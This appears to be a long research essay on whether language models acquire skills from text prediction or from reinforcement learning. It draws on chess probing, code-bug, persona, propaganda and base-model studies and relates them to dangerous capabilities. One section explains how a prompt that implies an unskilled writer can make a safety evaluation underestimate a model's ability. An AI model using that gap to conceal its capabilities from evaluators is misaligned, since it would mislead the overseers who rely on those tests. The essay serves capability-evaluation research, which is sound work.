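People often argue that a language model cannot really be doing chemistry or arithmetic because it only predicts the next token. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that this confuses the task a system was trained on with the way the system works. He compares training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced. Someone doing a sum uses a brain that evolution shaped, but they are doing arithmetic, not thinking about reproduction. Alexander thinks the brain also learns largely by predicting what its senses will register next, so a child learns addition partly because it is the best way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

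His example from inside a language model is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. A model that relied only on which words tend to come before a break would do badly, because a break depends mainly on how many characters the line already has. The researchers found that Claude counts these characters, represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Nobody designed this method; it developed during training because it improved the predictions.

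The reply works against arguments based on the training task alone. If predicting line breaks can produce a method for counting, predicting chemistry papers could produce a method for working out reactions. It may not, however, because line breaks are far more common in text than the chemistry that matters for weapons.

It is also consistent with the work of McCoy and colleagues, who claimed that the training task affects everything else the system does, not that a predictor can only predict. Alexander accepts something similar when he writes that human and machine thinking differ because of what each was trained to predict. Their different points about evolution can both be right. Alexander points out that people can do arithmetic with brains shaped by reproduction, while McCoy and colleagues point out that evolution left people prone to bad backs.

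### What finished text leaves out

A more specific complaint is that published work leaves out dead ends and failed attempts. This omission affects a model's skills as well as its knowledge, because a model trained on few examples of mistakes has had little practice at recovering from its own.

Small errors add up over a long task. If a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get the whole proof right only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Human mathematicians make mistakes too, but they notice many of them and go back to fix them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that one mistake anywhere ruins a proof, so a system that can write long proofs has to be able to find and fix its own errors.

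Imitation can make errors more likely as a task goes on. A model trained only on games between chess masters will sooner or later play a move that no master would. This leads to a position that masters seldom reach, so its training games offer little help and another bad move becomes more likely. The same could happen to a model that imitates polished exploit write-ups and then gets an error message that no write-up mentions.

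In practice, human text includes mistakes and corrections as well as polished work. Programmers post broken code on forums and others explain what is wrong with it, and databases of chess games include amateurs' blunders along with the moves that exploited them. A predictor can therefore learn something about recovering from mistakes. It can probably learn more of this for software than for persuasion or chemistry, because people seldom write about their failures to persuade someone, and chemists learn in the lab much of what to do when a reaction goes wrong.

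### Learning from what works

Reinforcement learning fills this gap because a model that makes its own attempts encounters its own mistakes. People who hold the raw-material view therefore think that text prepares a model to learn skills through practice.

Their best-known manifesto is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. They call the period dominated by ChatGPT and its relatives the "era of human data" and predict that learning from experience will replace it. They argue that imitation is limited because models have already trained on nearly all the best human text, that text can't contain new theorems or inventions, and a model that imitates people inherits their mistakes. A system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained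 on thinking from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that a machine would have to do the same.

They are almost as critical of training on human judgements, because if a person scores each answer by how good it looks, the model can never discover a strategy that is better than the person realises. They call the alternative a "grounded" reward, which comes from the consequences of an action. People can still provide one. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded score, while a cook who judges it from the recipe gives an ungrounded one.

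The disagreement with the imitation argument is partly about what a system should learn to predict. In his lecture slides, Sutton summarizes his view of knowledge as "to know is to predict experience". On this view, a chess player's knowledge consists of expectations about what will happen after each move, whereas a language model trained on chess books has learned to expect what authors will write about the move. Defenders of the imitation argument reply that these expectations largely match when authors are accurate, since what they write depends on what happened. The expectations differ where authors are wrong or silent.

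Silver and Sutton concede that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", and they mainly dispute whether it can go further. Most of the concern about dangerous skills remains, because a merely competent attacker can do a great deal of harm. On a stricter version of the raw-material view, even competence takes practice. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 on rare tasks gives this some support, but reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement, because o1 also writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and OpenAI has not published exactly how it works.

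### Why it helps if a computer can check success

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge an enormous number of attempts as good or bad. Mathematics written in Lean is close to ideal for this. As the Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program applies basic rules of logic to each step and rejects any proof with a gap. It applies the same standard however many proofs it checks and however elegantly they are written. Programmers have written versions of the core in several languages, so the others are likely to expose a bug in any one of them.

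AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using Lean to check them. In 2024, together with a geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of mathematicians could not have marked 100 million proofs. They might also have rejected some good ones for looking strange, which would create the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

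The three skills differ a lot in how easily attempts can be checked. A test computer can show within seconds whether an exploit worked, while checking whether an argument persuades requires people and checking a chemical procedure requires a laboratory. If skill comes from practice with a reliable check, software exploitation should improve fastest and hazardous chemistry slowest.

### Why practice needs somewhere to start

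Reward cannot create a skill from nothing. If every attempt at a problem scores zero, training has nothing to strengthen. A model with a chance *p* of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in *n* attempts with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts and makes 100 attempts at a problem, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once. Across thousands of problems, that would produce plenty of successes to learn from. At a success rate of 1 in a million, the chance falls to 0.01%.

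A model that has learned nothing is far less likely to succeed. If a problem has one right answer, 20 tokens long, and the model picks each token at random from a list as long as Beam's, its chance of success is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴. Reflection AI's whole reinforcement learning stage for Beam took a little over 100 million (10⁸) attempts. That many attempts would give 100,000 successes at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, but none if the model picked tokens at random.

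Chess is an exception. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. This worked because the rules allow only a few dozen moves in a typical position, and even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, which gives the system a win to learn from. A model asked for a working program or a synthesis route has no such short list of legal moves. Silver and Sutton themselves write that reinforcement learning mastered many simulated games but did not extend to open-ended problems, and that human text then offered a way around the difficulty.

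So the raw material has to include at least occasional success, which brings the raw-material view closer to the imitation argument. Most people would say that a base model that solves a problem once in three attempts has the skill but is unreliable. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, it is more natural to say that it has the raw material for the skill. There is no obvious success rate in between at which the description should change.

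Starting with easy problems can also take a model far beyond its initial ability. If it practises on problems that it solves one time in ten, it may go from almost never solving harder ones to solving them one time in 100, which is often enough to start practising on those. Researchers disagree about how far this goes in language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reward-trained models used lines of reasoning that their base models could already produce, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model.

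### What the three views predict

Researchers can compare the two views by removing text before pretraining, as well as by testing base models. If a model gets a skill from reading, removing the relevant text should weaken the skill permanently, unless the model can piece it together from other text. If the skill comes from practice, the model might recover it later by trial and error, provided that something can check its attempts. The table treats the form-only view as a claim about performance, because the claim about meaning makes no prediction on any of these points.

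| | Imitation argument | Form-only view | Raw-material view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model ability | Succeeds at real tasks when the prompt suggests a skilled author | Writes like an expert but fails when the work has to function, above all in unfamiliar cases | Knows facts and methods and manages single steps, but seldom completes a whole task |
| Effect of scale | Larger models acquire rarer and more difficult skills | Text becomes more convincing, with little gain in unfamiliar cases | Models gain more knowledge and a better starting point for practice |
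| Effect of removing text | The skill weakens, most of all where it shares little with other skills | The model loses the jargon and style, and had little real skill to lose | The model loses facts and starts practice from further back, but may recover where a check exists |
| Effect of rewarding success | The skill becomes more reliable and easier to bring out | Gains stay close to the tasks that earned the reward | Most of the skill appears at this stage |
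| Highest level reachable | About that of the best authors, and possibly higher if the model combines what many of them know | Expert in style and well below expert in substance | Competent from text alone, and beyond any human where success can be checked |

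## Whether models track how skilled a writer is

The imitation argument implies that a language model will estimate how competent an author is and write to match, mistakes included. This is hard to check in ordinary prose, because few documents come with a measurement of the writer's ability. Chess games usually do, because chess websites give each player an Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. Under the standard formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should take about 95% of the points in a long match.

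### Estimating a chess player's rating

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games people played on the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which listed the moves but not the players' ratings. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won more often than not against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, which plays at a rating of about 1300. In a sample of 100 of the model's games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

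Karvonen then used linear probes to find out what the models had computed about each game. As a model processes a game, each of its layers produces a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it is below. Karvonen set the weights using games with known ratings and left the model unchanged. A weighted sum can't compute much on its own, so an accurate probe suggests that the model had already computed the answer.

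Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, which are hard to tell apart, so the probe only had to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network does this well because it still passes on a scrambled version of the moves, and the moves alone reveal something about the players' skill. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025), models that only count short sequences of moves had to sort games into seven rating bands. After eight moves by each player, they chose the right band 31.7% of the time, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. The best evidence that Karvonen's model learned to estimate skill is therefore the 21-point gap between the trained and untrained networks.

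A probe can also find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen tested whether changing a model's estimate of skill would change how it played. He averaged the larger model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other to get a "skill" direction. He added this direction to the model's internal numbers, or subtracted it from them, while the model played Stockfish. He repeated this with the smaller model. Games started either from the usual board or after 20 random moves. The table gives each model's win rate over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

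| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen thinks the gain after random moves was large because a game that opens with nonsense looks like a game between bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill direction did not teach the larger model any chess, so the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% came from ability it already had but was not using. There was less unused ability in games with a normal start, perhaps because the training games' average rating of 1690 was already above the model's own level.

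The win rate after random moves did not return to 69.6%, possibly because strange positions are harder for the model whatever it infers about the players. Changing a single direction is also a crude way to alter its estimate of their skill.

### Why a model can have more skill than it shows

Suppose that in some chess position strong players find the best move 90% of the time, weak players find it 30% of the time, and every player who misses it makes the same blunder. A model that assigns a 5% probability to the player being strong, and weights its prediction accordingly, gives the best move a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. If it assigns 95% instead, the best move's probability is 0.87. The model has the same knowledge of chess in both cases. Lowering the sampling temperature would make the model blunder more often in the first case, because the blunder is already the more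 likely move.

Karvonen's results are consistent with this. His probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares on the board. They were most accurate at this in the model's middle to late layers, and most accurate at identifying player skill in the final layer. He suggests that the model computes the position and the possible moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that its estimate of their skill then influences which move it selects.

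A model can't show skill that it lacks, even when it is predicting a strong player. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, giving it both players' ratings at the start of each game. They had it play people online, setting its rating to match its opponent's. Against opponents rated 1100, Allie performed at about 1134, so it could play down to a weak player's level. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at only 2136. Setting the rating to 2500 and always choosing the most likely move raised this to 2260, still well short of expert play.

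Allie reached 2528 against the same class of opponent when the researchers let it search, which means trying out sequences of moves and judging where they lead before choosing one. The search used only what the network had learned from human games. So a model given more computing time may exceed the highest level it reaches through prompting.

Skill is unusually easy to infer in chess, because one number captures most of a player's skill, the record contains every move, and both players are nearly always trying to win. A persuader, by contrast, may be good with one audience and bad with another, and a chemist's report leaves out much of what the chemist did. Style can also mislead. A hacker may write careless English and excellent code, and a chemist writing for schoolchildren will sound less expert than they are. Karvonen's models had only chess to learn, so all their capacity could go to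 it. A general language model has far more to learn, so its estimates of any one kind of skill may be rougher.

### Code that follows bad code

Programs are the next best place to look because a computer can check whether they work. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) predicted that such a model would continue confused code with more confused code, and insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could write better code.

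The researchers tested Codex on 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions. These solutions were either all correct or all contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The gap in performance between buggy and correct examples grew with the size of the model, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. One would expect this if larger models are better both at programming and at recognising a poor programmer.

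Codex may instead have performed worse because the buggy examples were unlike its training data. The researchers doubted that this mattered much, since public code contains a lot of poor work and they had chosen common kinds of mistake.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger effect, with success rates on one set of problems falling from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. But the flaw was in the unfinished program that the model had to complete, so a correct answer had to work around it. The paper suggests that the models either failed to detect the flaw or detected it but could not work around it. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in other, finished problems, so the model could answer correctly without working around them. The Codex experiment is therefore the better test of whether a model matches the skill of the writer before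 it, even though its effect was smaller.

More recent work on code models without assistant training is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of one-line bugs from real Java projects, each paired with its fix. When the models wrote the line themselves, they reproduced the bug far more often than the fix. Yet some measures based on the probabilities the models gave each token consistently favoured the fix, so the models may have known something about the right answer that their output didn't show. Memorisation explains part of the result, because models were more likely to reproduce a bug that had been in their training data.

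### Expert and novice prompts after post-training

Codex was not post-trained as an assistant. Developers now train most models to give good answers to whatever users ask, which could weaken any tendency to match the skill of a weak writer.

Simply telling a model to answer at a particular skill level now has little effect on its accuracy. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 post-trained models questions from the US medical licensing exam, the SAT and a Cambridge test of English reading, and told them to answer as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy usually moved in the expected direction, but typically by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, for example, GPT-5 scored 94.6% with no role and 93.9% as a weak student.

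*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found slightly larger effects in nine models on 27 tasks. The models were told to play people with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Each step towards a more specialised expert raised it by 0.8. A model that tracks competence would show this pattern, but five steps of education add only about 3.5 points. Details unrelated to competence, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. Because models are so sensitive to irrelevant details, small gains from an expert role are weak evidence that they are estimating skill.

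Giving a model an expert role can make it sound more expert but answer less accurately. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a brief expert role and 66.3% with a long one. The same roles improved the format and tone of written answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role description puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

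Education researchers have the opposite problem, because they want models to play convincing beginners so that trainee teachers can practise. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" an expert's methods once it has learned them. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that when models were asked to think aloud as novices, their responses were more coherent and more focused on the solution than what real learners say. The paper suggests this may be because experts wrote most of the worked solutions in training text. If so, the cause is partly pretraining, since few beginners write down their confusion as they work.

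The most direct recent evidence comes from Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska's *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026). They collected cases in which a model playing a schoolchild had shown more skill than its role allowed, such as subtracting correctly when the child was supposed to have a misconception, and ran the same situations again. GPT-5.3-chat showed too much skill in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it got only the teacher's question, and in 88.3% when it also got the earlier conversation. A model that judged the speaker's ability from the text so far should have done better with the conversation, which contained the child's earlier answers. But the teacher's earlier turns may also have pushed the model towards the right answer. The percentages overstate how often this happens in general, because a model had already failed in every case tested.

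More capable models generally stayed in role better in these tests, although asking for more reasoning did not reliably help. More capable models may therefore also be better at performing below their ability when a prompt calls for it.

Post-training may have taught models to write as one fixed character, a competent assistant, instead of adapting to whoever seems to have written the text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that post-training consistently makes models match human behaviour less closely, across model families and sizes, and that the decline is larger in newer models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-trained models gave similar answers whatever identity the prompt assigned them. Both findings are consistent with base models adapting more to the author, but neither is specifically about skill.

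Stating a person's skill level still affects a model's answers after post-training, but the effect is small and unreliable. This doesn't settle whether examples of bad work still lower the quality of the answers, because three buggy programs give a model much more information than a label such as "weak student". Li and colleagues gave their models no examples of real students' mistakes, and they note that such examples might have made a difference.

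### How a prompt can hide a dangerous skill

A safety test can underestimate a model's skill if its prompt suggests an unskilled writer. Suppose testers check whether a base model can exploit software flaws by giving it a clumsy description of the task, followed by code full of beginners' errors. The model may continue as a beginner would, and its score would then reflect the skill of the writer the prompt suggests more than the limit of its own ability.

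Predicting an unskilled writer lowers a model's score on some tests more than on others. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge are fairly well protected, because testers usually take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose a writer knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random. A model that predicts this writer perfectly gives the right letter a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 and each wrong letter 0.15, so it still scores full marks. The method fails where unskilled people share a misconception, because the most likely letter is then a wrong one.

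Long tasks lack this protection. In an exploitation challenge, the model reads its own earlier commands, so after a few clumsy mistakes it may infer that the attacker is unskilled and make more. Post-trained models are probably less prone to this, but the weak effects of role descriptions on exam answers are only weak evidence that early mistakes would matter little in a task with hundreds of steps.

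*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can make the model do it. This definition includes hidden skill, so testers who follow it would try several prompts, including some that begin with skilled work, and report both the best and the average result. Hu and colleagues found that telling a model it is an expert can lower its scores on factual questions, so that prompt alone is not enough. Even the best prompt may miss some ability, since Allie gained nearly 400 rating points from search.

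## What base models can do before further training

Base models offer the most direct test of the imitation argument because they have been trained only to predict text. They are awkward to test because they don't reliably follow instructions, so testers have to write the start of a document that a skilled person might finish. A low score may reflect a poor start rather than a lack of skill in the model.

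### GPT-3's propaganda

The best-documented test of a dangerous skill in a base model was run in December 2021. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda with articles written by davinci, a GPT-3 base model. They started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. Each made a claim, often a false or debatable one, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

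For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point. They also gave it three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers threw out only texts that were too short or too long.

The survey covered 8,221 US adults. Each first rated four of the six claims without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control. They then read an article on each of the other two topics, written by either the propagandists or GPT-3, and rated the two remaining claims.

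| What respondents had read | Agreed or strongly agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with an edited prompt and the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the original articles. After a human reader removed the two GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended point, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

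Editing the prompt had a similar effect. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers cleaned up the three example articles and replaced the excerpt with a plain statement of the claim. The output may have improved because GPT-3 inferred a more capable author from the better-written examples, or because the claim was stated more clearly.

The 52.7% figure is probably too high. The researchers chose the best article on each topic by how much respondents agreed after reading it, so some of the chosen articles will have scored highest by luck. A propagandist would have to choose by judgement or pay for a survey.

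Davinci had no instruction training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists it among the "base GPT-3 models", separately from instruction-trained models such as davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001. OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the page for davinci's replacement, says that GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following". Instruction-trained models became the default on OpenAI's service only in January 2022, after the survey.

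So a model trained only to predict text could write propaganda that was about as persuasive as real propaganda. This counts against the raw-material view, according to which a base model can manage single steps but seldom a whole task. It counts less against the form-only view, since persuasion may depend largely on form.

The original articles were not very good, however: only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy, and barely half thought them well written. Many people had probably never heard the claims before, so even a dull article that presented one as news might have raised agreement. Goldstein and colleagues didn't test dull articles, so they can't say how much of the effect came from skilled persuasion.

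Propagandists have since adopted AI tools. *Generative propaganda* studied a state-backed website before and after it began to use them. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the site then published much more and its articles stayed as credible and persuasive as before.

### Counting success over many attempts

Picking the best of three articles is a small case of repeated sampling, in which testers let a model try the same task many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate is:

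pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. Suppose a model tries a chess puzzle ten times and solves it three times. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts, and 21 of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as *k*, the number of attempts allowed per puzzle, grows. For example, one model might solve each of ten puzzles on 20% of its attempts, while another always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per puzzle, the first model solves 20% of the puzzles on average and the second solves 60%. With five attempts, the first solves 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, on average, while the second still solves 60%. With eight attempts, the first reaches 83%.

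Pass@k is a poor measure of skill on questions that a model can get right by guessing. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question, like those in WMDP, will include the right answer 99% of the time.

How useful a given success rate is depends partly on how easily the user can tell which attempts succeed. A 1% rate is useful to an attacker who can run 100 candidate exploits and keep any that work, but much less useful to someone who would have to try 100 chemical procedures in a laboratory.

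### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

OpenAI argued in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that post-training was a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, and that it could teach the model little because it used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into pretraining. That argument has weakened since then. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for as long as its pretraining, and on more chips.

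Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

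The reward-trained models solved almost no competition problems that their base models could not. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. Researchers call this effect sharpening. Training concentrates a model's output on a few approaches that often work, and the model loses others that occasionally worked.

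Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, since the tests checked only final answers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's written solutions to 25 school-level problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Their programming tests are less useful for judging base models because they started from models that already had some post-training.

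*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so it could already solve these problems but often didn't. The paper also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

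Better sampling can sometimes replace further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a method that compares longer stretches of text and favours answers that the base model gives a high probability as a whole. This is slower than lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately, without regard to the text that follows. Base models sampled this way matched reward-trained ones when each had a single attempt.

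Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute the explanation for why power sampling works in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. When they trained models to match the method's theoretical target closely, the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from finding answers that the base model already rates as likely. Under either explanation, the right answers came from pretraining.

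These results all concern short mathematics problems, which pretraining text covers heavily. Results might differ for agents, which have to use tools and react to what happens over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three sets of agent tasks. It gave the base models a simple prompt and a program that accepted variations in how they phrased their commands.

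The base models did much worse than their post-trained versions on a single attempt but often overtook them within 128 attempts. In a simulated online shop, the largest Gemma 4 model in the study completed over 85% of tasks at least once before post-training and 56% after it. The table shows the underlying changes.

| Result over 128 attempts at each shopping task | Before post-training | After post-training |
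|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% of tasks |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Model size made a large difference. In the shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model still had not after 128 attempts. The comparison may understate the post-trained models' ability, because Oh and colleagues turned off those models' extended reasoning before acting, which is a large part of what reward training improves.

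Other researchers have found abilities that do seem new. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in a family of synthetic puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The model had failed about 12,800 attempts across 100 test puzzles before this training, so its original success rate was very likely below 1 in 4,000, though it might not have been zero. The model had also already gone through instruction training, so it was not a base model.

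*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study of agents by Zhai and colleagues in which training over many steps improved models beyond what their base versions could do. This conflicts with the results from the simulated shop, though the two studies used different training and tasks.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Pengxiang Cai and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck. In a common method, a model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training credits each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing.

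To fix this, the researchers had a stronger model write solutions to 20 hard problems. The student model had needed more than 32 attempts to solve ten of them and had failed to solve the other ten in 256 attempts. It first learned from the solutions and then practised, and the researchers ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

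The new abilities in that experiment came from imitation, and practice made them reliable. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in distillation, where a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Their reward-trained models did not do this.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles these results most convincingly. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added real ability only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Tests on school mathematics don't meet the first condition, but the synthetic puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* probably do.

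Studies disagree about when reinforcement learning merely sharpens what a model can already do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining. This widened the range of what the model could produce, and sharpening appeared only when supervised fine-tuning came first. But Yue and colleagues saw sharpening in their mathematics tests even when they applied reinforcement learning straight to base models. Perhaps those base models had already read so much instruction-style text that they behaved as if fine-tuned.

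For the three dangerous skills, this suggests that reinforcement learning will mostly make a model more reliable at tasks its training text covers well, such as ordinary programming. It can add more abilities in rarer kinds of work, if the model sometimes succeeds and the results can be checked. Software exploitation may well meet both conditions.

### Repairing software, and the tests that are missing

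The closest evidence on software exploitation comes from bug repair. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, gave six base models 500 real bugs from open-source projects. To fix a bug, a model had to find the relevant file, change it and get the program's tests to pass. Each base model continued a record that began with three steps taken by an instruction-trained model. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the fix. They also gave a model one hint if it tried to submit without changing anything, and one if it kept repeating a command.

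With one of the two set-ups tested, the models fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs on a single attempt, and between 23% and 59% within eight attempts. The top single-attempt result shows that a base model can fix more than a third of real bugs on its first try, which takes much more than imitating the look of code.

The layout of the record strongly affected the success rate. On a sample of 100 bugs, one Qwen model succeeded 33% of the time with a layout that resembled ordinary documents and 4.3% of the time with a rigid data format. Testing only the rigid format would have made the model seem barely able to program.

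Post-training raised single-attempt success from 34% to 49% for that Qwen model and from 38% to 74% for MiMo-V2.5. These gains are approximate because the finished models ran in a different set-up. After a failed test, the base models made a valid new change about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the finished models. This fits the complaint that published text contains too little about recovering from mistakes. MiMo's base model also often kept exploring without ever making a useful edit.

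Repairing a bug and exploiting one both require working out what unfamiliar code does. But the repairer starts with a description of the problem, while an attacker may have to find it and then get past defences. The bug-repair scores are therefore evidence that prediction teaches much of the underlying programming skill, but weaker evidence about the ability to attack software.

The evidence on chemistry is even weaker. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports results on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters scored 35.9% with improved sampling, while its reward-trained version scored 35.4%. Random guessing would give 25%. The difference of half a percentage point is too small to be meaningful, and the scores don't separate chemistry from the other subjects, let alone isolate hazardous chemistry.

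Developers publish few results of this kind. Qin and colleagues observe that researchers use demanding agent tests "almost exclusively" after post-training, partly because the tests are designed for models that follow instructions. Developers usually track base models with exam questions or with the probability the models assign to records of good work, and neither measure shows whether a model can finish a task.

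This gap makes it hard to choose a safeguard. If a model can write exploits before any reinforcement learning, a developer who wants to prevent this has to change the pretraining text. If the skill appears only during reinforcement learning, the developer could change the training tasks instead.

Several companies release base models for anyone to download, and these models haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The results from the simulated shop suggest that a user willing to make many attempts could sometimes get more from a large base model than from the finished version. If the same is true of exploits, where a computer can check which attempts worked, testing only finished models would understate the danger.

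### Base models that learn from other models

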